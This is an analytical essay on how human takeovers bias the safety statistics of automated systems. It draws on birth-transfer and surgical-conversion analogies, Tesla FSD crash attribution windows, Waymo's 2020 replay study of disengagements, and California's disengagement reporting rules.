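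Fetal death occurred in 0.50 per 1,000 births completed outside a hospital (7 of 13,926) and 5.83 per 1,000 transfers (14 of 2,402), so *k* was about 11.6. The combined rate was 1.29 per 1,000, compared with 1.01 for planned hospital births. Births planned outside a hospital therefore look twice as safe as planned hospital births if an analyst counts only those completed outside one, and somewhat less safe if the analyst counts them all. The tipping point was a *k* of about 7.9.

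These numbers are small and don't establish that planning a birth outside a hospital is more dangerous for the fetus. The odds of death for all births planned outside a hospital were 1.27 times those for hospital births, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.98. After adjustment for the mothers' backgrounds and health, the estimate fell to 0.80, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.64. An earlier Oregon study, *Planned Out-of-Hospital Birth and Birth Outcomes* (2015), also counted transfers according to the mother's plan, but it found 3.9 deaths around the time of birth per 1,000 planned out-of-hospital births in 2012 and 2013, against 1.8 for planned hospital births, and the difference remained after adjustment.

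The value of *k* also depends on which harm the analyst counts. The Apgar scale rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, and a score below 7 after five minutes is a cause for concern. By Granger Howard and colleagues' counts, 1.7% of babies had such a score in completed births outside a hospital and 4.5% had one after a transfer, so *k* is 2.6. Including the transfers still raises the rate for births planned outside a hospital from 1.7% to 2.1%, which moves it from slightly below the hospital rate of 1.9% to slightly above it.

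For infant deaths, *k* is infinite, since there were none after completed births outside a hospital and seven after transfers. But the rate for all the planned births was still only 0.43 per 1,000, compared with 1.48 for planned hospital births, so including the transfers did not change the order. (The study gives no adjusted estimate for infant deaths, and mothers who planned a hospital birth had more health problems to begin with.)

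A similar problem arises when surgeons begin a keyhole operation and have to switch to open surgery. *The role of the robotic technique in minimally invasive surgery* reports that in CLASICC, a trial of bowel cancer surgery, 1% of patients died in hospital after keyhole operations and 9% after a switch. *Short-term and medium-term clinical outcomes of laparoscopic-assisted and open surgery* puts the trial's switching rate at 29%. If the 1% refers to completed keyhole operations, about 3.3% of all patients who started one died in hospital, more than three times the rate for completed operations alone.

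The effect can be much smaller. In *An artificial intelligence-designed predictive calculator of conversion*, a study of colon cancer patients, 2.8% of patients died within 30 days when their operation involved a switch, compared with 1.4% when it did not. About 11% of operations involved a switch, so including those operations raises the death rate by only about a ninth.

| Case | *h* | *k* | All-episode rate ÷ completed-only rate |
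|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 30 | 1.58 |
| Oregon births, death of the fetus | 14.7% | 11.6 | 2.56 |
| Oregon births, low Apgar score | 14.8% | 2.6 | 1.24 |
| CLASICC, death in hospital | 29% | about 9 | about 3.3 |
| Colon cancer, death within 30 days | 10.9% | 2.0 | 1.11 |

Some studies find no extra risk, but they may be too small to rule it out. *Effect of unplanned conversion to open surgery on resection margins and complications* pooled four studies of pancreatic surgery with 551 patients. It estimated a difference in 30-day mortality of 2 percentage points between patients who were switched to open surgery and those who were not, with a confidence interval from −4 to 7. Only 1.2% of patients died in the paper's larger set of 33 studies. With deaths this rare, the interval is compatible with a *k* of 1 and also with one several times higher.

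Surgeons often switch because a cancer is more advanced, so the switch itself may not have caused the extra deaths. The cause of those deaths matters when deciding whether surgeons should switch sooner or less often, but it doesn't change the all-episode rate, because a patient choosing between two kinds of operation cannot know in advance whether the surgeon will have to switch.

### Dropping the harm but keeping the episode

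An analyst can also leave out the harm that follows handovers while still counting the handed-over episodes. In the invented example, this gives 98 harms in 100,000 episodes, or 0.98 per 1,000. That is lower than the completed-only rate, and it would be correct only if every handover had ended safely. The mistake is easy to make when usage figures come from a log of everything the system started and harm figures come from a list of accidents while it was switched on.

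Drug researchers make the same mistake when they divide the number of patients with a recorded side effect by the total number in the trial, even though they stopped observing some patients early. As Unkel and colleagues explain, the result is the probability that a patient has the side effect while still being observed, so it is too low. If both groups in a comparison have this problem, the ratio between their rates can be too high or too low.

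### Miles, hours and informative censoring

Vehicle safety rates usually count miles, not trips. Suppose each episode in the example is a ten-mile trip, each handover comes halfway through, and all 60 harms in the handed-over trips happen after the driver has taken over. An analyst who stops counting at the handover has 98 harms in 990,000 miles, or 99 per million miles. Deleting the 2,000 handed-over trips would give 100 per million, and following every trip to its end would give 158. Keeping the miles before the handover makes the system look slightly safer here than deleting them does, even though it seems fairer.

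Statisticians call a case *censored* when observation ends before the outcome is known. Standard methods for rates over time can handle this if the censoring is unrelated to what happens next. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for medical researchers, explains that people lost from observation at a given moment must be as likely to have the event later as those who remain. Otherwise, the censoring is *informative*. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who respond badly to a drug and move to another hospital. The first hospital loses track of them when they are more likely to stop taking the drug.

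Noma warns that simply ending observation when people depart from a plan generally biases the result, and describes weighting methods meant to correct this. Ending observation when a driver takes over because the car is closing too fast on the one ahead biases the automation's safety record in the same way.

*Survival Analysis Part I* adds that little bias is likely if only a few patients are lost. This holds when the outcome is common. Suppose 2% of patients are lost and 30% of the rest relapse. Even if every lost patient relapsed, the overall figure would rise only to 31.4%. With an outcome that common, *k* cannot be much more than 3. When harm occurs in one completed episode in 1,000, *k* can be as high as 1,000, so a small loss can matter a great deal. In the invented example, losing 2% of episodes hides more than a third of the harm. Serious harm from a deployed AI system is usually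 rare, because a system that often caused it would not stay deployed for long.

*Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants* describes the bias similarly for patients who stop taking blood thinners: its direction depends on whether those patients are at higher or lower risk, and its size depends on how common stopping is. In the formula, the size depends just as much on how far their risk differs from that of patients who continue.

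Wang and Zhou faced this problem when they analysed what happens after a driver takes over. They estimated that 75.5% of dangerous approaches to a vehicle ahead resolved within five seconds. Observation ended early if the assistance came back on or the sensors lost the other vehicle, and the estimate assumes that these cases would have resolved as quickly as the rest. They point out that traffic may affect whether the sensors lose the vehicle, in which case the assumption fails. Among 994 cases in which the sensors tracked the same vehicle throughout, 78.0% resolved within five seconds. This is mildly reassuring, but those cases are also a selected group.

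### When nobody followed up

Suppose the company in the example stopped recording at every handover, so that nobody knows how the 2,000 handed-over episodes ended. An analyst can still bound the all-episode rate, which is 0.98 per 1,000 if none of them ended in harm and 20.98 if all of them did. The human rate of 1.30 lies between these bounds, so the analyst cannot tell from the records whether the system is safer than humans.

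Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the general rule that if an analyst assumes nothing about the missing outcomes, the distance between the bounds equals the share that is missing. Here that share is 2%, or 20 per 1,000. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the bounds, because a million episodes would come with 20,000 unknown outcomes.

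Bounds like these have never been popular. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested allowing for the worst case when some people don't answer a survey, but Cochran later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. His complaint is fair, since nobody believes that every handover ends in a crash. Manski replies that researchers should still start with the wide range and then add assumptions openly, because stronger assumptions make the answer more precise but less credible. The most common assumption, that missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones, would put the rate in the example at exactly 1.00, but Manski thinks it is rarely believable outside an ideal experiment.

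Weaker assumptions can also narrow the bounds. An analyst who is confident that handovers are at most 50 times as risky as completed episodes can lower the upper bound from 20.98 to 1.98. An analyst can also sort the missing cases by why they are missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this to estimate how common HIV is in Malawi. Some test results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. The paper treats those reasons as unrelated to infection, which narrows the bounds.

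If 1,200 of the 2,000 handovers were routine and no riskier than completed episodes, the bounds in the example would narrow to 0.99 and 8.99. But someone has to decide which handovers were routine. When Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 of their clips without seeing the first labels, the two sets of labels agreed only 79.4% of the time.

Following up some of the handovers would settle more than any of these assumptions. Finding 33 harms among them would raise the lower bound to 1.31, above the human rate, whatever happened in the rest. At the example's rate of harm, finding that many would take about 1,100 follow-ups. But to show that the system is safer, the company would have to find out how almost every episode ended. With a completed-only rate of 1.00, even 31 unknown endings in 100,000 episodes would push the upper bound past 1.30.

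### Rescues by people

The all-episode rate includes harm that the completed-only rate leaves out, but it is less cautious than it can seem because it also gives the system credit for harm that people prevented. In the example, 200 of the 2,000 handed-over episodes would have ended in harm without human intervention, and only 60 did. *k* is 30 because the handed-over situations were 100 times as dangerous as a completed episode and people prevented 70% of the harm.

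If those people had prevented all of it, the all-episode rate would have been 0.98, better than the human rate of 1.30. If they had been less attentive and prevented only half, the rate would have been 1.98. The system-alone rate is 2.98 in both cases because the software is the same.

People who step in also improve the completed-only rate by removing the most dangerous episodes from it. If nobody had stepped in, the system would have finished all 100,000 episodes, and 298 would have ended in harm.

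Taking over can also cause harm, for instance if a startled driver swerves into another lane. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 handed-over episodes ended in harm, but only 40 would have without the handover. The system-alone rate would then be 1.38. The all-episode rate of 1.58 would overstate the software's harm rate but still be correct for the service as people actually used it. In clinical trial terms, the all-episode rate follows a treatment policy strategy and the system-alone rate follows a hypothetical strategy.

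The system-alone rate is always an estimate, and better follow-up cannot change that. Even if the company knows how all 2,000 episodes ended, the rate could be anywhere from 0.98 to 20.98 without further assumptions or a simulation.

Comparing people with different habits can narrow that range. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records, taken separately, put patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients are alike, that chance must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6.

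The same reasoning applies to supervisors. Suppose a second group of drivers uses the same software for another 100,000 episodes but takes over in only 100 of them, and 285 of the others end in harm. The system-alone rate for this group is then between 2.85 and 3.85 per 1,000 episodes. If both groups face the same situations, that range applies to the first group too, and the software is clearly more dangerous than a human driver. But drivers who seldom take over may also choose easier roads, in which case the two groups' ranges measure the software's harm rate on different roads. The second group's records are more informative only because its drivers take over less often and so let more accidents happen.

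## How long after a driver takes over should a crash count against the system?

Crash records rarely cover a whole trip, so people who count driver-assistance crashes usually set an *attribution window*, the time after a system switches off during which a crash still counts against it. Without a window, every crash after a takeover is attributed to the human driver, but a very long window includes crashes the system had nothing to do with. In the United States, the debate is over whether to use five seconds or 30. Merck made the same kind of choice when it stopped counting heart attacks 14 days after a patient's last dose of rofecoxib.

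### Five seconds and 30 seconds

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. It steers, changes lanes and turns at junctions, on city streets as well as highways, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence the company prepared to get FSD approved in Europe, counts a collision as an FSD collision if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before it. Tesla says it uses this window because drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take control. The company says the rule captures crashes in which the driver switched FSD off, or FSD aborted by itself, shortly before impact.

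Tesla applies the same five-second limit when it scores its customers' driving. Its Safety Score uses the way people drive to predict how often they will crash. According to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, the score excludes driving with FSD on and the five seconds after it goes off, but counts driving after that as the customer's own.

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021 and revised in 2025, uses a 30-second window. At 70 mph, a car covers about 510 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30.

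Both rules catch crashes that an analyst would miss by checking only whether the system was in control at impact. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed in 2022, Autopilot, Tesla's older system, had typically given up control less than a second before impact, so an analyst with no attribution window could have blamed the driver. Tesla's five-second rule counts these crashes against the software.

### Slow reactions and slow recoveries

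Critics say five seconds is still too short. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025), a specialist in automated vehicle safety, calls the five-second window an intentional choice that removes some crashes from the calculation. He says drivers can take much longer than that to respond to an unexpected danger, and he expects that a 30-second window would reveal more crashes to which FSD might have contributed.

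Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised this objection in a letter to NHTSA, published in June (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked whether the agency had evaluated Tesla's five-second window and what it had concluded. The letter relies heavily on a Reuters investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy, published on May 28. Former Tesla workers who labelled video from customers' cars had described, among other things, a car hitting a concrete wall and others nearly striking children. A longer window would not add the near misses to Tesla's crash rate, because no crash followed.

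The senators argue that dangerous behaviour by the automation can force a driver to disengage "moments before a collision". That is a good reason to have a window, but a crash moments after a takeover would usually fall within five seconds. The senators also acknowledge that NHTSA describes its order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. A long window suits an early warning system because an irrelevant report only takes some of an investigator's time, while a missing one could hide a fault. In a safety rate, every irrelevant crash makes the rate less accurate, so NHTSA's choice of 30 seconds doesn't show that Tesla should use the same number.

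Drivers' slow reactions are mainly a reason to allow a longer window after the software aborts. A driver who takes over by braking or turning the wheel has already noticed the danger when the window begins. A driver who notices too late crashes with FSD still on, and any rule counts that crash. But when the software aborts, the driver may first have to realise that it has done so, and this takes up part of the window.

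The time a driver needs to get the car out of trouble after taking over is more important. Suppose FSD turns the wrong way into a one-way street. The driver takes over at once, looks for somewhere to pull in, and hits an oncoming car twelve seconds later. The software caused this crash, but Tesla's rule would not count it against FSD.

Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of dangerous approaches to a vehicle ahead were still unresolved five seconds after the driver took over, when Tesla would have stopped counting crashes against the system. This supports Koopman's suspicion that a five-second window misses some crashes. It doesn't show how many, because most dangerous approaches don't end in a crash and drivers also take over for hazards other than the vehicle ahead.

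### Twenty-six crashes in San Francisco

In San Francisco, whether automated test cars looked safer than Uber drivers depended on whether crashes after last-moment takeovers were counted. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, studied cars that Waymo, Cruise and other companies tested in the city with safety drivers on board between December 2019 and November 2022. They found 145 crashes in 9.2 million miles. The automation was on at impact in 119 of them and had disengaged just beforehand in the other 26, or 18%.

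Counting all 145 crashes gives a rate of 15.7 per million miles, 22% higher than the 12.9 from counting only the 119. Uber drivers in the city had 15.5 crashes per million miles. The test cars therefore look 17% safer than Uber drivers if an analyst leaves out the 26 crashes, and about equally safe if the analyst includes them.

Chen and Shladover included the 26 crashes because each car had been driving itself until right before the crash, which in their view made the system responsible. They identified these cases from the written descriptions in the crash reports rather than by setting a time cutoff. They largely presumed that the system was responsible, since in half of the 145 crashes the test car was standing still and another driver may well have been at fault. They also warn that Uber drivers may not have reported all their crashes, and that the data were too limited to establish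 whether automated cars were safer than human drivers.

National figures suggest that a 30-second window can add even more. Espeland analysed 1,437 crashes of light vehicles whose automated driving systems were on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. The yearly percentages imply that about 400 of these crashes happened with a safety driver on board. The automation was on at impact in about 270 of them and off in about 130, so going from no window to 30 seconds increases the count by nearly half.

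The length of the window matters less for robotaxis as safety drivers disappear. In the second half of 2021, the automation was off at impact in 39% of the crashes Espeland counted. By the first half of 2025, that had fallen to 4%, because 89% of the crashes involved cars with no safety driver to take over. Privately owned cars with driver assistance still have a driver, so the length of the window matters as much for them as it did before.

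### How many crashes would erase Tesla's lead?

Tesla compares FSD with both the average American vehicle and manually driven Teslas. It calls the second comparison the most direct and statistically valid because the cars belong to the same fleet and send their data through the same system. That is a real strength, but the comparison is also an as-treated analysis with a five-second grace period. If a driver switches FSD off and crashes ten seconds later, the crash counts toward manual driving instead of FSD.

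In February 2026 Tesla released crash totals for the United States and Canada, reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). Teslas using FSD had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had more than 16,000 in about 35 billion miles. Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that works only once. This definition is a bigger problem in comparisons with other companies' cars. The rates are 0.19 and 0.46 per million miles, so FSD had 59% fewer major collisions per mile.

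Now suppose that a 30-second window moves *x* crashes from the manual group to the FSD group. With miles in billions, the two rates are equal when:

(830 + *x*) / 4.4 = (16,000 − *x*) / 35

FSD's lead over manual driving disappears if about 1,050 of the major collisions counted as manual happened between five and 30 seconds after FSD disengaged. That is more than all the collisions Tesla attributes to FSD, but less than 7% of those it attributes to manual driving. If the crashes were added to FSD's total without being subtracted from the manual total, it would take about 1,180.

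The figures had changed little by July 2026, when *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gave Tesla's US rates as one major collision per 5.5 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million miles without it.

The totals make FSD's lead look more robust than it is, because people use FSD more on highways, where crashes are rarer for everyone. Tesla's European dashboard reports each type of road separately. Its North American counts cover January to October 2025 and include only those FSD cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4. The last column shows how many crashes would have to change groups to erase the lead on each type of road.

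| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | Major collisions, manual with active safety | FSD's lead | Crashes needed to erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 in 1,206 million miles | 2,430 in 11,409 million miles | 45% | 104 |
| Main through roads | 29 in 201 million miles | 1,153 in 2,511 million miles | 69% | 59 |
| Busier town roads | 162 in 423 million miles | 6,275 in 8,258 million miles | 50% | 152 |
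| Local streets | 49 in 82 million miles | 2,810 in 2,812 million miles | 40% | 33 |

The four rows add up to about 350 crashes. Pooling all the roads would give about 550, because the pooled figures attribute the safety of highways to FSD. FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual drivers overall, but only 49% fewer than manual drivers would have had on the same mix of roads. On local streets, reclassifying around 15 crashes would be enough to make the remaining difference statistically insignificant.

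Results from small samples are even easier to overturn. 金融界 reported that Tesla counted six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres of FSD driving off the highway in five European countries, and that it estimated FSD to be about 2.8 times as safe as manual driving. At the manual rate, there would have been about 17 collisions over that distance, so eleven more FSD collisions would eliminate the difference.

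### Is that many plausible?

Tesla's published rates don't show how many crashes happened between five and 30 seconds after FSD disengaged. Outsiders can't easily get that number from NHTSA's public files either, because Tesla has the details of its crashes redacted, as Koopman and the senators complain. There are two rough ways to judge whether that number could be large enough to matter.

Espeland's figures for test cars can serve as a pessimistic guide. If FSD's crash count rose by the same proportion, nearly half, when the window grew to 30 seconds, its lead on the same mix of roads would shrink from 49% to about 23%. This probably exaggerates the effect, because some of the test cars' crashes must have happened in the first five seconds, which Tesla already counts. But the effect could also be larger, because trained safety drivers may recover from a bad situation better than Tesla owners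 do.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of Tesla, uses the regulator's crash files to count the company's driver-assistance crashes in which an airbag deployed from January to September 2026. There were 950, of which 536 were on highways and 414 elsewhere. The count covers crashes reported under the 30-second rule and includes those with Autopilot as well as FSD.

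FSD would tie with manual driving at about 0.43 major collisions per million miles. The February totals covered twelve months, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog. At the pace implied by those totals, Tesla owners would drive about 3.3 billion miles with FSD in nine months. A tie would then require about 1,400 major collisions, or about 1,260 after allowing for the mix of roads. The regulator's files contain 950, even with the Autopilot crashes included. The number needed for a tie is probably higher than these estimates, because use of FSD was growing quickly.

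This suggests but doesn't prove that the choice of window exaggerates Tesla's lead without accounting for all of it. The two counts don't match exactly, because Tesla's definition of a major collision includes some in which no airbag deployed but another restraint did. Crashes that Tesla never learned about, or reported late, would also be missing from the files. The rest of FSD's lead could still come from easier miles or from wrecked cars that sent no data.

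Motorhead draws a gloomier conclusion from the same files. Airbag crashes rose by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere compared with the same months of 2025, and Motorhead says miles grew more slowly than that. If so, FSD's crash rate may be rising, but it could rise for some time before it reached the rate for manual driving.

Raw crash counts can't settle this question. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. But a fleet that drives more miles will have more crashes even if each mile is as safe as before.

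### Crashes that would have happened anyway

A long window can lead to the opposite mistake, counting crashes that the system didn't cause. Suppose a driver leaves the highway and switches FSD off to drive the last few streets home. Twenty seconds later, another car runs a red light and hits them. At 30 mph, the Tesla has travelled nearly 900 feet since FSD went off, but the 30-second rule still counts the crash against the automation.

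Suppose, for illustration, that FSD disengages once every ten miles and that the car is then traveling at 30 mph. Over 4.4 billion miles, there would be 440 million disengagements. The car would cover about a fifth of a mile in the 25 seconds between the two limits, so those stretches would total about 92 million miles. At the ordinary rate for manually driven Teslas, drivers would have about 42 major collisions in that distance, regardless of what FSD had done beforehand. A 30-second window would add all 42 to FSD's 830. If most of the driving were on local streets, where crashes are more common, the number would be closer to 90.

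By the same numbers, those 25 seconds would have to be about 25 times as dangerous as ordinary manual driving to produce the break-even figure of 1,050 major collisions in 92 million miles. If FSD went off every two miles, they would need to be only five times as dangerous, because the window would pick up about 210 unrelated crashes. So the more often people disengage the system, the more unrelated crashes a longer window will count against it.

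A company with complete logs could avoid choosing a single cutoff. It could group crashes by the time since the system switched off, divide the crashes in each group by the miles driven in that stretch of time, and compare each rate with the rate for ordinary manual driving on similar roads. If the crash rate was ten times normal in the first five seconds, three times normal in the next five and normal after that, a ten-second window would include nearly all the extra crashes. Counts based on existing windows generally aren't adjusted for miles driven.

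Even then, some of the excess might not be caused by the software. A driver who takes over in a snowstorm faces a higher risk for the next half hour, and would have faced it in a car with no automation. Comparing miles driven after a takeover with manual miles in similar snow would help. But Tesla acknowledges in its European dashboard that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, traffic or time of day.

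### A crash that no window can explain

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where drivers have to turn right. It went straight, left the road and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that the driver said the car was in self-driving mode. Police later arrested him for manslaughter, and by mid-July he had not entered a plea.

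The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, released its first findings in July. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had FSD engaged at the time of the crash but had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said instead that the system was not engaged at the time, because the driver had manually overridden it (Transport Topics, 2026).

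In both accounts, the driver pressed the pedal. The accounts differ on whether a system is still on when a person overrides part of what it does, and an analyst has to settle that before applying a time window. If FSD was on at impact, as the NTSB's wording implies, the crash counts against it under every rule. If the override switched it off, the crash counts under Tesla's rule only if the driver pressed the pedal less than five seconds before the car hit the house, and the preliminary report doesn't give that timing.

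Neither answer would establish why the woman died. FSD could have been on at impact without causing the crash, or it could have created the danger even if it had been off for 20 seconds. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its investigators may want to know why the driver pressed the accelerator, what FSD was doing before that, and whether the car should have stopped him. Tesla lists protection against pressing the wrong pedal as an active safety feature, but the preliminary report does not mention that feature.

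Such a crash should stay in FSD's total even if the driver turns out to be entirely to blame, because Tesla's manual total also includes crashes in which drivers pressed the wrong pedal, and many in which somebody else was at fault. Excluding crashes based on fault from only one group would bias the comparison, and doing so for both would require investigating thousands of collisions. Koopman, who is otherwise largely critical of Tesla's method, considers it good practice that the company counts crashes without regard to blame.

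## What can a record show when people step in, on board or remotely?

An attribution window, however long, counts only crashes that happen, so it misses those a test driver prevents by taking over and braking in time. The test cars in Chen and Shladover's San Francisco study crashed about as often as Uber drivers, but each car had a trained person on board to prevent crashes, so the crash reports can't show how often the system would have crashed on its own. Estimating that rate requires reconstructing what the software would have done after each takeover.

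### Replaying 6.1 million miles

Waymo tried this in 2020. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, examined 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators in the driver's seat. They also included 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. Whenever an operator had switched off the automation, they simulated what the car would have done otherwise:

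1. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over, along with the sensor recordings, and simulated the next few seconds.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with another road user, who at this stage moved exactly as in real life.
3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's real movements with those predicted by a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions.
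4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

The third step is there because people react to what a car does. In an example from the paper, the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, but the operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the replay kept that driver's real speed, it would show a rear-end collision with the slowing car, though the driver would probably have slowed down too.

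The cars touched something 20 times in real life, or 3.3 times per million miles. The replays added 27 contacts, for a total of 47, or 7.7 per million miles. Two of the 20 real contacts would have been worse if the operator had not taken over, so the team counted them as simulated, and the table shows 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones.

| Expected severity | Real contacts | Simulated contacts | Total |
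|---|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this estimate, the operators prevented more than half of the contacts, and the ones they prevented were worse on average. Thirteen of the 29 simulated contacts carried a real chance of injury, compared with four of the 18 that actually happened.

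These numbers are small, but the types of crash differ more sharply. In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car, which an operator can do little about. Of the 15 angled collisions, in which one vehicle crosses or turns into another's path, 14 happened only in simulation. Angled collisions make up 24% of fatal crashes on comparable American roads, and rear-end collisions only 5%. An engineer who studied only the real contacts would have missed nearly all the angled collisions.

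Schwall and colleagues stress that other people had broken a rule or made a mistake in nearly all 47 cases, including the eight serious enough to set off an airbag. One of these people was driving on the wrong side of the road, and another ran a red light. But in five of those eight cases a human operator took over and either avoided the crash or made it milder, so other people's mistakes don't show that the crashes were unavoidable. Schwall and colleagues respond that Waymo's operators aren't typical drivers. Waymo selects them for their good records, trains them and monitors them for drowsiness, and they can concentrate on spotting trouble because they don't have to steer. An ordinary driver might not have done as well in those five cases.

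### How far to trust the replays

In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the replay showed no contact. The other 29 did, so there were at least 29,000 disengagements, or about one every 210 miles. Most had nothing to do with safety. But the result depends heavily on the no-contact replays being right. If one in a thousand of them missed a contact, the number of simulated contacts would double.

The method is more likely to miss contacts of this kind than to invent them. The team used its models of human reactions only when the first replay showed an overlap, so the models could remove a contact but never add one. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, the operator takes over and brakes hard, and the startled pedestrian steps back. Without the operator, the software might have driven straight on. In the replay the pedestrian still steps back, so the car passes through an empty crossing and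 the team counts the case as harmless. Schwall and colleagues accept that some cases without a simulated contact could have ended in a collision.

The reaction models also use a single fixed response for each situation, although real people's responses vary. A near miss that would have become a crash one time in five therefore counts as no crash, while one that would have become a crash four times in five counts as a whole crash. The first error lowers the crash total and the second raises it, but near misses are much more common than crashes, so the total is probably too low. The team suggests using probabilities instead, which would correct this.

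Other choices made Waymo look worse. The team assumed that the wrong-way driver, probably drunk or exhausted, would have done nothing to avoid a collision, and so counted a 29 mph impact with Waymo's stationary car. They also replayed each case with the software the car was running at the time. Using the newest version would have unfairly improved the result, since Waymo's engineers had improved the software by studying those disengagements.

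Outsiders cannot check the reaction models, because Waymo keeps them private. The replays also stop after a few seconds and ignore any second impact. A fleet with no severe contacts in 6.1 million miles could still have a true rate as high as one every two million miles. Schwall and colleagues say they had too few miles to judge severe crashes. They also warn against comparing their total with police records, which leave out most of the trivial bumps included in that total.

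The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes 2019 software in Chrysler minivans and Waymo has since moved to driverless service. The real and simulated contacts together came to 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles, while Waymo's driverless cars have since had 0.29 per million. The software may have improved, the replays may have been too pessimistic, or the later roads may have been easier, and the two figures aren't enough to tell which. Companies that still test with drivers on board have the same problem Waymo had in 2019, since those drivers can prevent crashes the software would have had on its own.

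### California's disengagement reports

Outsiders can't run such replays because they don't have the software or the sensor recordings. For years they had a cruder number instead, from the yearly disengagement reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required of every company testing automated cars on public roads.

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the automated mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For each one, companies had to describe the cause in plain language, give the type of road, and state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. They also reported their automated miles, which made it tempting to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

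Such a ranking depended on what each company thought safety required. Suppose a test driver takes over because a cyclist wobbles, and a replay later shows that the software would have left plenty of room. The company could decide that safety had not required the takeover and leave it out of its report. Waymo read the rule narrowly. In a footnote to the 2020 study, Schwall and colleagues say they count every time the automation goes off, while California's definition covers only certain disengagements relevant to safety. But the regulator, the California DMV, said in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which goes well beyond the wording of the rule. If Waymo and the regulator could read the same rule so differently, two companies could too.

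Even with an agreed reading, the ranking would not have been a good guide to safety. Suppose two companies each drive a million miles with identical software. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and has 500 disengagements and one crash. The other tells them to wait until they are sure, and has 50 disengagements and four crashes. The second company would look ten times better. A company could also improve its ranking by testing on quiet roads. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies did not have to file disengagement reports for commercial service, so the ranking left out the cars that carried the most passengers.

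### What replaced them

California abolished the reports in new rules that it adopted on April 28, 2026. Companies must instead report three kinds of event, along with their mileage:

- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving "on a sustained basis".
- **Immobilizations.** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely.
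- **Hard braking.** A test car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher.

The DMV says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed failures with voluntary and routine takeovers. Companies had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting, and commenters on the draft rules had proposed reporting system failures instead. The DMV's complaint is fair, because a regulator would have learned nothing from most of Waymo's 29,000 or more disengagements in Phoenix.

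But a company still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. The rounding error that shut down the automation in a Pony.ai test car in October 2021 clearly counts. The car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds. Four of the simulated collisions in Waymo's 2020 study are harder to classify. In each, Waymo's car was slowing to turn right when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over, and the replay showed that the software would have turned into the other car's path. Safe operation clearly required those takeovers, so they fitted the old definition. Under the new one, a company could argue that the software had made a bad decision but had not malfunctioned. Another company might report all four, because the new definition also covers "degraded" performance.

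These takeovers matter most to anyone planning to remove the driver, because the software had not detected that anything was wrong. In the old reports they could be hard to find among routine events, but the new rules may allow a company to leave them out.

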